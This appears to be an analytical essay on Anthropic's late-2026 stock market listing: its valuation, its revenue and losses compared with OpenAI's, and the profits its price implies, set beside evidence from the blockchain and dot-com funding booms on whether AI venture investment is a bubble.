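News organizations reported the same closing price for Anthropic's first day of trading but different valuations, because they counted different numbers of shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued the company at $1.3 trillion, while ABC News valued it at $1.75 trillion.

Before it enlarged the sale, Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares after the listing, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh). *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reported a market value of $999.5 billion at the November 24 low, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The fully diluted count, which adds options and similar rights, is much larger, at about 18 billion ($1.75 trillion divided by $97.17).

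| Moment | Share price | Value with 13.2 billion shares ($ trillion) | Value with 18 billion shares ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | 1.10 | 1.49 |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | 1.47 | 2.01 |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| Lowest price, November 24 | $75.61 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| December 3 | $119.68 | 1.58 | 2.15 |

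Both counts are correct, but they suit different comparisons. Stock market rankings normally use existing shares, so the smaller value should be compared with Apple's $5.1 trillion or Microsoft's $3.8 trillion. The larger value should be compared with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May.

The choice of which shares to count also changes how expensive Anthropic looks. CP24's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026) put the company's $1.5 trillion value at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Counting only existing shares lowers that multiple to about 29 at the same share price.

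### What the first prices can prove

Anthropic's listing did not bear out the common worry that private valuations might collapse as soon as outsiders can set the price. Its May valuation works out at roughly $58 a share, excluding the shares it sold in November. Investors who paid that were more than 40% ahead at the offer price and about 30% ahead at the November 24 low. Square's shares, by contrast, came to market 42% below the price in its last private round.

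Whether $1.5 trillion was the right price is much harder to judge from the first day. Within two weeks of the listing, the shares had traded between $75.61 and $123.18, valuing the company at $1.36 trillion to $2.22 trillion on a fully diluted basis. Anthropic's likely profits over the coming decades can't have changed by 60% in that time. Much of the movement must have come from changes in investors' mood, interest rates or the supply of shares for sale. CP24 links the early fall partly to a wider sell-off in technology shares.

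The public offering was small, at about 1.13 billion shares including the underwriters' option, or 8.5% of those in existence. When so few are for sale, a modest number of enthusiastic buyers can set the price for the whole company. The supply will grow, because Anthropic let some employees and other insiders sell part of their holdings from the first day and will release more shares for sale after its earnings announcements. Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the underwriters. This is weak evidence that they thought the price was too high, since founders with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some shares anyway.

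Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 stock index on December 21, and investment products worth more than $800 billion follow that index, according to *Nach dem Rekord-Börsengang* (2026). Funds that copy the index will have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever the price, and other investors may have bought earlier to sell to them. This may have contributed to the record price of December 3.

A first-day price shows that some investors paid that price for a small part of the company, and that early investors have a way to sell their shares. It does not show that all the shares could be sold at that price, or that the company will earn enough profit to justify it.

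### Revenue earned and annualized revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its annualized revenue had reached roughly $81 billion by October 31, up $10 billion in one month.

OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled around the same time. It ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That implies a target of a little over $60 billion. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly, but it has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to rely on leaked figures.

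Quarterly revenue can rise after the annualized rate has stopped growing. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to $40 billion a year, but the annualized rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September. If it stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though monthly revenue has not grown since September. Similarly, a company that has started losing customers can report a good quarter before the decline shows in its accounts. Annualized revenue shows such changes sooner, but it is based on a single month.

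The two companies also count sales through partners differently. Anthropic reports everything the customer pays (gross), while OpenAI's $50 billion leaves out the partner's share (net). Profit is the same either way, but gross counting makes a company look larger and its profit margin lower.

News organizations widely reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, but Axios explained a month later that this figure counted partner sales in full, to match Anthropic's method. Counting them this way adds $20 billion a year, so the difference between September's $70 billion and November's $50 billion reflects a change in accounting rather than a fall in revenue.

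The choice between gross and net revenue also affects which company looks cheaper. OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion is 17 times its annualized net revenue and 12 times its annualized gross revenue. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is about 19 times its gross revenue, so its investors paid more per dollar of sales than OpenAI's would have at its March valuation. SpaceX was the most expensive of the three, at about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, although that multiple uses revenue for a full past year rather than the latest annualized rate.

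### Losses that mean different things

Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, and concludes that it remains nowhere near profitable. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the company still had all but $10 billion of the money it had raised, so it can't have spent anywhere near $42 billion more than it took in. Most of the 2025 loss was almost certainly a paper loss, like the $72.4 billion it recorded in the first half of 2026, when its convertible notes and similar contracts rose in value.

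Operating results leave out those changes, so they are a better guide to the business. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. The Next Web reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI in the same quarter, or $1.09 per dollar. Counting OpenAI's revenue gross would improve its ratio but not bring it close to Anthropic's. Adjusted figures commonly exclude some real costs, such as paying staff in shares.

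The two largest frontier AI companies were in very different financial positions by late 2026. Anthropic could roughly cover its costs, apart from the rising computing bills it had agreed to, while OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for each one it earned. In October alone, Anthropic added annualized revenue equal to a fifth of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's stalled revenue isn't evidence that demand for AI had stopped growing. Customers may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Xinhua mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

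Stock market investors nevertheless sold all kinds of AI shares when The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's shortfall. By mid-afternoon on December 4, AMD had fallen 7.8%, Broadcom 8.1% and the computing company CoreWeave 12%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). In Tokyo, SoftBank went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. Nvidia fell about 8%, but it had problems of its own, including a late quarterly report and a Senate inquiry into chips that ended up in China. AMD, Broadcom and CoreWeave sell chips or computing, and OpenAI has promised to buy enormous amounts of both, so investors had reason to worry about whether it could pay.

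### What a price requires

A share price can be turned into a claim about future profit. Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year. This is about twice what they could get from a ten-year US government bond in December 2026, which seems modest for such a risky company. Suppose also that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no further shares. Then:

1. After ten years at 10%, $1.5 trillion has to become $1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion.
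2. By then Anthropic would be a mature company. If investors pay 25 times its yearly profit, it needs to earn $3.9 trillion ÷ 25 = $156 billion a year.

The fully diluted value is the right starting point, because people who hold options will share in those profits. The table repeats the calculation for other prices and for other multiples of profit:

| Company and starting value | Value needed after ten years ($ trillion) | Yearly profit at 20 times earnings ($ billion) | At 25 times | At 35 times |
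|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $852 billion (March round) | 2.2 | 110 | 88 | 63 |
| Anthropic, $1.5 trillion (offer price) | 3.9 | 195 | 156 | 111 |
| SpaceX, $1.77 trillion (offer price) | 4.6 | 230 | 184 | 131 |
| Anthropic, $2.15 trillion (December 3) | 5.6 | 279 | 223 | 159 |

Very few companies have ever earned $156 billion in a year. Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion in 2022, when war had pushed up the price of oil. In their last full financial years before February 2026, Alphabet earned about $132 billion, Nvidia $120 billion and Apple $112 billion. Nvidia's profit was growing fast and reached about $43 billion in the final quarter of that year, already above the $39 billion a quarter needed to meet the target. An extremely successful technology company could therefore reach it. But at 25 times earnings, the three AI companies together would need to earn $428 billion a year,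 more than the $364 billion that Alphabet, Nvidia and Apple earned combined.

The revenue required depends on the profit margin. If Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it needs about $620 billion a year, nearly eight times its annualized revenue in October. It would have to grow by 23% a year for a decade, and would end up almost as large as Amazon or Walmart, which each had sales of about $700 billion in their latest financial years. If it keeps half, as Nvidia does, it needs $311 billion, which would take growth of 14% a year. Competition matters more than the size of the market, since even $620 billion is only 2% of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic has claimed.

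The basic calculation understates the profit the company needs in two ways. First, it assumes no new shares, although AI companies issue them constantly to pay staff and raise money. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the required profit rises to about $190 billion. Second, it assumes the company is certain to succeed. If investors see an even chance that the shares will end up worthless, the company has to earn $311 billion a year if it succeeds for investors to expect the same return.

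Investors might accept a return below 10%. At 8% a year, the required profit falls to about $130 billion, which is still roughly what Alphabet earned. Dina quotes a comment to Reuters by Varun Datta, founder of the investment firm Truth Ventures, that Anthropic could be exceptionally successful but the price already reflects much of that success. Shareholders will do well only if the company does better than investors already expect.

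### Forecasts of AI have mostly been too low

So far, expectations have more often been too low than too high. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

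Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they passed $100 billion in July. The latest figures, $81 billion for Anthropic in October and $50 billion for OpenAI in November, add up to $131 billion. That sum mixes gross and net revenue, but adjusting for the difference would still leave it well above the forecast. Anthropic got about 44% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, and if the marketplaces kept a fifth of those sales, the combined total would fall to about $124 billion.

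Todd was more optimistic than most but still expected too little progress. He predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

These results weaken the argument that a valuation must be wrong because it assumes unprecedented growth. People who said that about Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025 were wrong by a wide margin. But Todd's scores are weaker evidence on whether $1.5 trillion is too high, because the forecasts covered revenue and technical progress over 18 months, while the valuation depends on profit over decades, after competitors have had time to respond. Forecasters who have underestimated growth for years may also raise their predictions too far just as growth slows.

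Todd's finding about company leaders is more relevant to investors, who get their figures mainly from the companies. If leaders were slightly too optimistic even in a period that surprised almost everyone else, their targets are better read as the upper end of what is likely. OpenAI fits this pattern. It missed its fourth-quarter target by nearly 20% in a year when its annualized revenue roughly doubled.

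### The first year, and who lists next

Shares in large technology companies often do poorly in the first year after listing. Facebook went public in May 2012 at $38 a share, fell below that price on its second trading day and had lost more than half its value by September. Its shares took more than a year from the listing to return to $38. Uber's shares were more than a quarter below their offer price after a year. There are exceptions, such as the chip designer Arm, whose shares more than doubled in the year after it listed in 2023.

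The pattern also holds in larger samples. In *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), Jay Ritter followed 1,526 US companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. In the three years after their first day of trading, their shares returned about 34%, compared with 62% for similar companies that were already listed. Young companies did worst. Companies tend to list when investors are enthusiastic, which would explain both the high initial prices and the low returns afterward. But almost all of Ritter's companies were far smaller than Anthropic, so his average is only a rough guide to how its shares will perform.

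A company's first year after listing does not show whether the expectations were right, and this applies to Anthropic's 44% gain by December 3. Facebook, now Meta, had a bad first year but later became worth more than ten times its 2012 listing value. Anthropic's quarterly accounts will be more useful evidence, especially on whether revenue keeps growing faster than the cost of the computing the company has promised to buy.

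Few other companies of this size are close to a listing. Of the four that took most of the venture money in early 2026, Anthropic and xAI are already on the stock market and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, which leaves OpenAI. Databricks, valued at over $100 billion, is another candidate, but it sells data software and does not compete to build the most capable models. Investors will therefore have to judge many trillion-dollar pitches from two or three listings, all by companies that had already raised more private money than almost any others.

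In November OpenAI was raising $30 billion in what Dina says is probably its last private round before going public. Its prospectus would give investors audited figures for revenue and losses. They could also compare those figures with Anthropic's accounts, which private investors did not have when they valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March.

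## How AI funding compares with the blockchain and dot-com booms

SpaceX and Anthropic have not yet traded for a full year, so the best evidence on how investments like these turn out comes from earlier booms. Blockchain companies raised money in two waves, first from the public in 2017 and 2018, then from venture funds in 2021 and 2022. The dot-com companies of the late 1990s relied on venture funds and early stock market listings.

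### Selling tokens to the public

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep together, with no single operator. Bitcoin, the first, records payments in its own currency. Later networks let programmers create new units, called tokens, and in 2017 and 2018 well over a thousand projects sold tokens in initial coin offerings (ICOs). A typical offering worked like this:

1. The founders published a "white paper" that described the network they wanted to build and the purpose of its token, such as paying for file storage.
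2. Buyers sent bitcoin or ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and received tokens in return.
3. The founders kept some of the tokens and spent the proceeds on development.
4. If an exchange listed the token, buyers could sell it, often long before the network worked.

Token buyers usually got no shares, no vote and no claim on profits. The quoted value of a token project has the same weakness as a post-money valuation. If founders create a billion tokens and sell 200 million of them at 10 cents, they raise $20 million. The project is usually valued by multiplying that price by the total number of tokens, which gives $100 million, although four fifths of the tokens have never been sold.

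Howell, Niessner and colleagues (2020), in *Initial Coin Offerings*, examined more than 1,500 ICOs that raised $12.9 billion in total, or a little under $9 million each on average. They measured success by whether the organization behind the token hired more people and stayed in business, which is harder to inflate than a token's price. Projects did better if they disclosed more, made credible commitments and showed signs of quality. These are correlations, so they don't show that more disclosure would have saved a weak project.

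Howell and colleagues also tested whether an exchange listing helps a project grow. Simply comparing listed and unlisted projects would be misleading, because exchanges presumably prefer promising ones. They therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a token's chance of a listing but should affect hiring in no other way. They found that a listing led to higher employment later. The chance to sell tokens early apparently helped some projects, although a project can hire people while its token buyers lose money.

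The largest offerings raised far more than the average. Block.one, the company behind the EOS network, raised about $4.1 billion in the year to June 2018, equal to nearly a third of the total in the study's sample. In 2019 it paid the SEC $24 million, or 0.6% of the proceeds, to settle charges that it had not registered the sale. The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion, but the SEC sued before the company delivered any tokens, and Telegram agreed in 2020 to return more than $1.2 billion. By then the ICO boom was over. Ether had lost about 80% of its value during 2018, which also shrank the budgets of projects that had kept their money in ether.

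### The venture boom of 2021 and the fall of FTX

Venture investors put $30 billion into crypto companies in 2021, more than in all previous years combined and nearly four times as much as in 2018, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021), in *Investors poured a record $30 billion into crypto in 2021*, which gives figures from PitchBook. Galaxy, a crypto investment company, counted $33 billion. Galaxy has an interest in the industry's success, and it raised a $175 million crypto venture fund of its own, as Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto giant Galaxy raises $175 million for first venture fund*, reported. But its 2021 total is close to PitchBook's, and it has published the longest series:

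| Year | Venture capital for blockchain companies ($ billion) | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (PitchBook) | 8 | — |
| 2021 | 33 | 2,018 |
| 2022 | More than 20 | — |
| 2023 | Less than 10 | — |
| 2025 | 20 | 1,660 |
| 2026, first quarter | 4 | 355 |

A dash marks missing data. The limits for 2022 and 2023 follow from Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital*, which describes 2025 as the biggest year since 2022 and more than double 2023.

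At its peak in 2021, the blockchain sector received about 5% of the world's venture capital, according to Blockworks (2022). AI companies raised about $257 billion that year on the OECD's broad definition, nearly eight times as much as blockchain companies.

Rounds above $100 million made up 67% of blockchain funding in 2021 and 73% of AI funding in 2025, but AI funding was more concentrated in the very largest rounds. The five largest AI deals of 2025 took about a quarter of all AI funding. For blockchain, Cryptonewz's *Breaking All Records* lists $1 billion each for the exchange FTX and the bitcoin company NYDIG and $725 million for the gaming company Forte, which together come to about 9% of PitchBook's total for the sector. Blockchain investors spread their money across many highly valued companies, and Galaxy's *2021* counted at least 43 unicorns among the companies that raised money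 that year.

Investors valued FTX, the most famous failure, at $32 billion in January 2022, and it filed for bankruptcy that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. Alameda also held large amounts of FTT, a token FTX had created. When doubts about FTT spread, customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days, and FTX could not pay them. Sequoia wrote off its investment of about $214 million, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

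Fraud destroyed FTX, so its collapse is weak evidence about AI companies but better evidence about how carefully investors check a company when they are competing to invest in it. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the stake of just under 8% for about $1.3 billion in 2024. Even if later funding rounds had halved that percentage, the stake would have been worth almost $60 billion at Anthropic's listing price, nearly twice what investors once valued FTX at.

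Blockchain funding was already falling before FTX failed. It went from $10.5 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $8 billion in the second quarter of 2022. Blockworks' *Funding Wrap* gives a figure of $5.5 billion for the third quarter. Cryptonews' *Crypto Investment Declines for Fifth Consecutive Quarter, Fails to Find Bottom* gives $2.3 billion for the second quarter of 2023, which is 78% less than at the end of 2021. Token prices had fallen too, and venture funding usually followed the price of bitcoin after a short lag, according to Galaxy's *Crypto & Blockchain Venture Capital* (2021).

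That link has since weakened. Bitcoin rose strongly after January 2023, while crypto funding recovered slowly and went mostly to established companies. In the third quarter of 2025, seven deals made up about half of the $4.65 billion raised, according to Omelchenko's *Seven Deals Made up 50% of Q3 Crypto VC Activity*. In the fourth quarter, the four largest deals took 62% of the money, almost exactly the share of the world's venture capital that four AI companies took one quarter later. The largest of the crypto deals was $3 billion for Revolut, a digital bank that also offers crypto trading. Without that deal, Galaxy's total for 2025 would be $17 billion.

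Blockchain's share of all venture capital was between 4% and 5% in 2025, about the same as in 2021, because blockchain funding and venture capital as a whole had both shrunk. Blockchain's share then fell to about 1.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Galaxy (2026) counted only eight new crypto venture funds that quarter, the fewest since 2020. It attributes the weak fundraising partly to investors' interest in AI, but also to losses from 2022 and 2023 and to funds that let institutions buy bitcoin on the stock market. Falling token prices made fundraising even harder. Bloomberg's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (2026) describes crypto funds turning to ordinary startup goals, such as products that people keep using and paying for.

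### Promises for networks and promises for companies

Blockchain founders promised enormous value too, but often to a network rather than to their own company. The best-known version of the argument is USV's *Fat Protocols* (2016), an essay that Joel Monegro wrote at the venture firm Union Square Ventures (USV). On the internet, he argued, shared protocols such as the rules for sending email created immense value, but companies such as Google and Facebook captured most of it. He expected the reverse for blockchains, for two reasons:

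- The data sit on a shared network, so no company can lock users in by keeping the data to itself. Competitors can build on the same records, which holds down each company's profit.
- People need the network's token to use it. Successful applications therefore raise demand for the token, and its rising price attracts more developers, who build more applications.

At the time, all bitcoins together were worth about $10 billion, while the largest companies built on Bitcoin were worth a few hundred million dollars. Monegro predicted that a network's value would always grow faster than the combined value of the applications on it. VentureBeat objected that the argument depends on speculation in the token. OpenZeppelin, a company that writes blockchain software, agreed that networks as a group would capture most of the value, but expected each one to capture little, because anyone can copy a network's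 code and start a competitor.

Coinbase, a US exchange for buying and selling tokens, is a good test of Monegro's claims. Investors valued it at $1.6 billion in August 2017, when all bitcoins were worth around $56 billion. When its shares first traded in April 2021, it was worth about $86 billion and bitcoin about $1.2 trillion. Coinbase's value had grown more than fiftyfold and bitcoin's about twentyfold, so the prediction about growth was wrong over those years. But bitcoin was still worth about 14 times as much as Coinbase, which fits Monegro's broader claim about where most of the value would go.

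Other large blockchain companies are harder to separate from their tokens. Binance, which became the world's largest crypto exchange, raised about $15 million in 2017 by selling its BNB token. It promised to spend a fifth of its profits buying back and destroying BNB, so token holders benefited indirectly from the company's success. In 2025 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which also backed OpenAI and Anthropic, paid $2 billion for a minority stake in Binance itself. Ripple, a payments company, raised $500 million in late 2025 at a valuation of $40 billion. It also held tens of billions of XRP tokens, worth more than $40 billion at the market price. Investors evidently either did not believe that Ripple could sell all its XRP at that price or put little value on its business.

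Coinbase and Binance became large by charging fees on trades rather than by running the networks that Monegro had in mind. Companies for trading, investing and lending also received the most venture money in 2021, more than 41% of the sector's total. Their income depends on how much people trade tokens. Coinbase's revenue fell from $7.8 billion in 2021 to $3.2 billion in 2022, and the company went from a profit of $3.6 billion to a loss of $2.6 billion.

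Some blockchain founders made promises about their own companies. Bankman-Fried told the Financial Times in 2021 that buying Goldman Sachs was not out of the question for FTX. But someone who believed in fat protocols could expect a network to be worth a trillion dollars without expecting any company to be. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, promise that the value will go to the company itself. They own their models, charge for access and offer investors shares in the resulting profit.

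USV has applied its old question to AI, asking in its newsletter whether value would go to the models or to applications (USV (2024)). USV's *The Rebel Alliance* argues against what it calls the "Fat Models" bet on OpenAI and Anthropic. USV expects customers to combine models, memory, payment systems and other components from many companies. Its reasons are that the best models now have only a small lead in commercial work, that companies want to be able to change suppliers, and that AI agents have to work across many firms' systems. USV invests in makers of such components, so it has a financial interest in this outcome.

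The essay supports its case with three examples from the history of computing. The personal computer broke up IBM's integrated business, the web weakened Microsoft's hold on the desktop, and Android runs on more than 70% of smartphones. But Apple, which sells the more closed system, is now worth $5.1 trillion, and Microsoft is worth $3.8 trillion. An open ecosystem can attract most users while an integrated company keeps much of the profit. The examples therefore support the claim that AI will have room for many companies more strongly than the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic are overpriced.

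### The dot-com bet on getting big fast

Many internet investors of the late 1990s believed that the first company to dominate an online market would keep it. By that logic, a startup had to "get big fast," spending heavily to win customers before competitors arrived and worrying about profit later. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) examines whether this belief led investors to make too few bets and to make them too large.

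Most studies of venture capital cover only companies that raised money, but Goldfarb and colleagues used 1,142 requests for funding sent to a single US venture fund, which turned down most of them. They kept the 788 internet businesses that had launched a website with something to sell and had complete records, then followed them through 2004. Only 14% of these businesses ever received venture capital.

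About 48% of the dot-coms were still operating in 2004, either independently or under a new owner, contrary to the popular belief that nearly all of them failed. In most years after the crash, between 6% and 15% of the remaining companies closed. By comparison, an average of about 15% of early American car makers and television makers closed each year, as did about 10% of early tire makers.

Survival was not clearly related to how much money a company raised. Companies in the study with venture capital were 23% less likely to close in a given year, but the estimate is compatible with anything from half the risk of other companies to a risk 18% higher. Venture money may therefore have helped, but raising a large sum was probably not essential for survival.

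Survival is also a poor measure of success for investors, who can lose most of their money in a company that stays open. The study therefore looked separately at 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million, for a total of $2.92 billion:

| Outcome by 2004 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Closed | 69 |
| Sold or listed, for $72.6 million on average | 17 |
| Still private | 52 |

The first two groups together returned −44.5% a year. If all 52 private companies had later sold for as much as the 17, the return on the whole group would have been 11.1%, which Goldfarb and colleagues consider optimistic.

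This is fairly strong evidence that getting big fast was a bad strategy for the typical dot-com, but weaker evidence that it was a bad investment for investors as a group. By the paper's calculation, a single company returning $10 billion, comparable to Amazon, eBay or Yahoo, would have raised the group's return to a typical venture level. The paper also cites Hendershott (2004), who found that a dollar of venture capital invested in more than 435 dot-coms was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of the gain came from a few companies funded between 1995 and 1997. Later investors funded the same strategy but mostly missed the companies for which it worked.

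### How investors can all make the same mistake

Goldfarb and colleagues attribute the large bets to a belief cascade, in which people copy each other's decisions and stop using their own information. This can happen quickly. In a simplified version, investors choose one after another between large and small bets. Each has private information that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier investors chose but not why.

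1. The first investor follows her own information.
2. The second does the same. If he makes the same choice, there are now two pieces of evidence on one side.
3. The third investor has only one piece of information, so even if it points the other way, it makes sense to copy the first two. Her choice then tells the fourth investor nothing new, and everyone after her copies too.
4. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start again.

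The whole group makes the wrong choice one time in five. If 21 investors had instead pooled their information and voted, they would have been wrong only about 6% of the time.

Results can end a cascade, but they arrive late. In 1998, the press judged online shops by their revenue and number of customers, and most shops met expectations. It wasn't clear until after Christmas 1999 that few of them could make money. Venture firms could then have switched to smaller bets, but in the model, their investors can't tell good new investments from bad old ones, so they stop funding both. Commitments to internet venture funds fell from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001. Listings of venture-backed internet companies fell from 44 in a quarter to none.

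The theory also implies that too few people started internet companies, because founders stayed out of markets that a heavily funded competitor had already entered. The high survival rate fits this, but Goldfarb and colleagues concede that it is their only direct evidence, and survival rates in other industries and decades are an imperfect comparison. Their sample also came from one fund, although the venture-backed companies in it resembled those in the wider market.

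Investors in frontier AI also believe in getting big early. They have a better reason, since nobody can train a frontier model on a small budget, whereas many online shops could have started small. That reason is weaker for the many AI startups that build products on other companies' models. If investors give one such startup $500 million because they think only the largest can win, they may be repeating the mistake of 1999, even if OpenAI and Anthropic are sound investments.

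### Three booms side by side

The table compares the three booms. A dash marks missing data.

| | Dot-com, 1995–2000 | Blockchain, 2017–2022 | AI, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share of venture capital | — | About 5% (2021) | 81% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Largest company's share of venture capital | — | About 0.15% (FTX's $1 billion round, 2021) | 19% (OpenAI, January–September 2026) |
| Main sources of money | Venture funds, stock market | Token buyers, then venture funds | Technology companies and large funds, then stock market |
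| Revenue near the peak | Amazon: $1.6 billion (1999); whole sector: — | Coinbase: $7.8 billion (2021); whole sector: — | Anthropic: $81 billion; OpenAI: $50 billion (annualized, late 2026) |
| Physical assets | Servers and warehouses; fiber-optic cable laid by telephone companies | Computers for "mining" new coins | AI chips and data centers |
| Usual way of cashing out | Early stock market listing | Selling tokens; a few listings | Late and very large listings |
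| Losses afterward | Nasdaq index down 77%, 2000–2002 | Bitcoin down about 77%, November 2021–November 2022 | Not yet known |

Who funds a boom affects how it can end. Dot-coms went public early and often needed more cash soon afterward, so many ran out when share buyers lost interest. Anthropic has a large cash reserve, and its biggest suppliers are profitable companies that can keep investing through a bad year. But those suppliers also count on AI companies to pay for computing. If several suppliers cut back together, a frontier company could lose investors and credit at once.

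Booms can also leave behind useful assets. Telephone companies went bankrupt after laying too much cable, and internet companies then used it cheaply for years. CoreWeave, now a large AI computing company, began by mining ether. AI data centers may also be reusable, but the loans behind Anthropic's expansion finance chips that cost about three times as much as the buildings. Companies typically write off computing equipment within about six years, while cable can last for decades. An AI crash would therefore leave behind assets that lose value faster than the dot-com era's cable did.

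AI companies earn far more revenue than companies in the earlier booms did, even after adjusting for inflation, but Coinbase's results are a reason not to rely too much on this difference. In 2021 Coinbase kept 46 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, more than most AI companies can expect to keep soon. Its revenue then fell 59% in a year because its customers had been taking part in the boom. Some AI revenue also comes from startups that pay with venture capital, and it would shrink if they could no longer raise money. But businesses that use AI to write software or answer customers have reasons to keep paying that do not depend on share prices.

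### Is AI venture funding a bubble?

In a bubble, an asset's price rises well above what its future cash payments justify because buyers expect to resell it for even more. Bubbles are hard to identify while they last because nobody knows what those payments will be.

In December 2025, Stanford judged that the venture market was probably in an AI bubble. He pointed out that prices had risen sharply, that people in the market talked about "AI versus the rest," and that envy and fear of missing out drove much of the investment. He thought OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could still be major successes, but he expected many other AI investments to disappoint because investors had paid too much or because dominant companies would leave the other companies little room.

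These signs describe how investors behave, and each can appear without a bubble. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Greenwood, Shleifer and You studied 40 cases since the 1920s in which the stocks of a US industry had at least doubled within two years. Prices then fell by at least 40% within two years in 21 of those cases, so a sharp rise is a serious warning of a crash but doesn't reliably predict one.

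Talk of "AI versus the rest" is just as ambiguous, because investors would also talk this way if AI really were the better investment. Fear of missing out would be clearer evidence, but Stanford doesn't measure it. Possible signs include investors skipping normal checks, or paying more for similar companies after a competitor has made money on one.

People who reject the comparison with 2000 usually point to earnings. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, argued in October 2025 that the leading AI companies have earnings, unlike many dot-coms. This is a good argument for Nvidia or Google. It is weaker for OpenAI, which still spends far more than it earns, and it does not apply to startups without a product.

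Pástor and Veronesi (2005), whom Goldfarb and colleagues cite, question whether even the dot-com prices were irrational. Great uncertainty about a company's growth can by itself justify a high price. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year, and investors are sure that its profit will grow by 20% a year for ten years, to $6.2 billion. If they instead see equal chances of no growth and of 40% annual growth, the average growth rate is still 20%, but the average profit after ten years is $15 billion. They can reasonably pay more than twice as much for the uncertain company. If it then does not grow, its price will collapse, even though the original price was reasonable.

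This works for AI companies whose growth really is that uncertain, but it also makes it almost impossible to tell from prices alone whether there is a bubble. It is more useful to check whether prices have grown faster than results. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its valuation.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations have risen steeply since Stanford's warning, so anyone who sold AI shares because of it would have missed a large gain. But that does not prove him wrong. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the Nasdaq index stood at about 1,300. It peaked at more than 5,100 in March 2000, but by September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, below its level when Greenspan spoke.

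Stanford's judgment is most convincing for the companies below the top. Late-stage valuations have risen steeply across the US market, and investors have valued some AI companies in the billions before they had anything to sell. Far less revenue supports those valuations than supports Anthropic's. They also depend on several companies each winning a market that may have room for only one or two.
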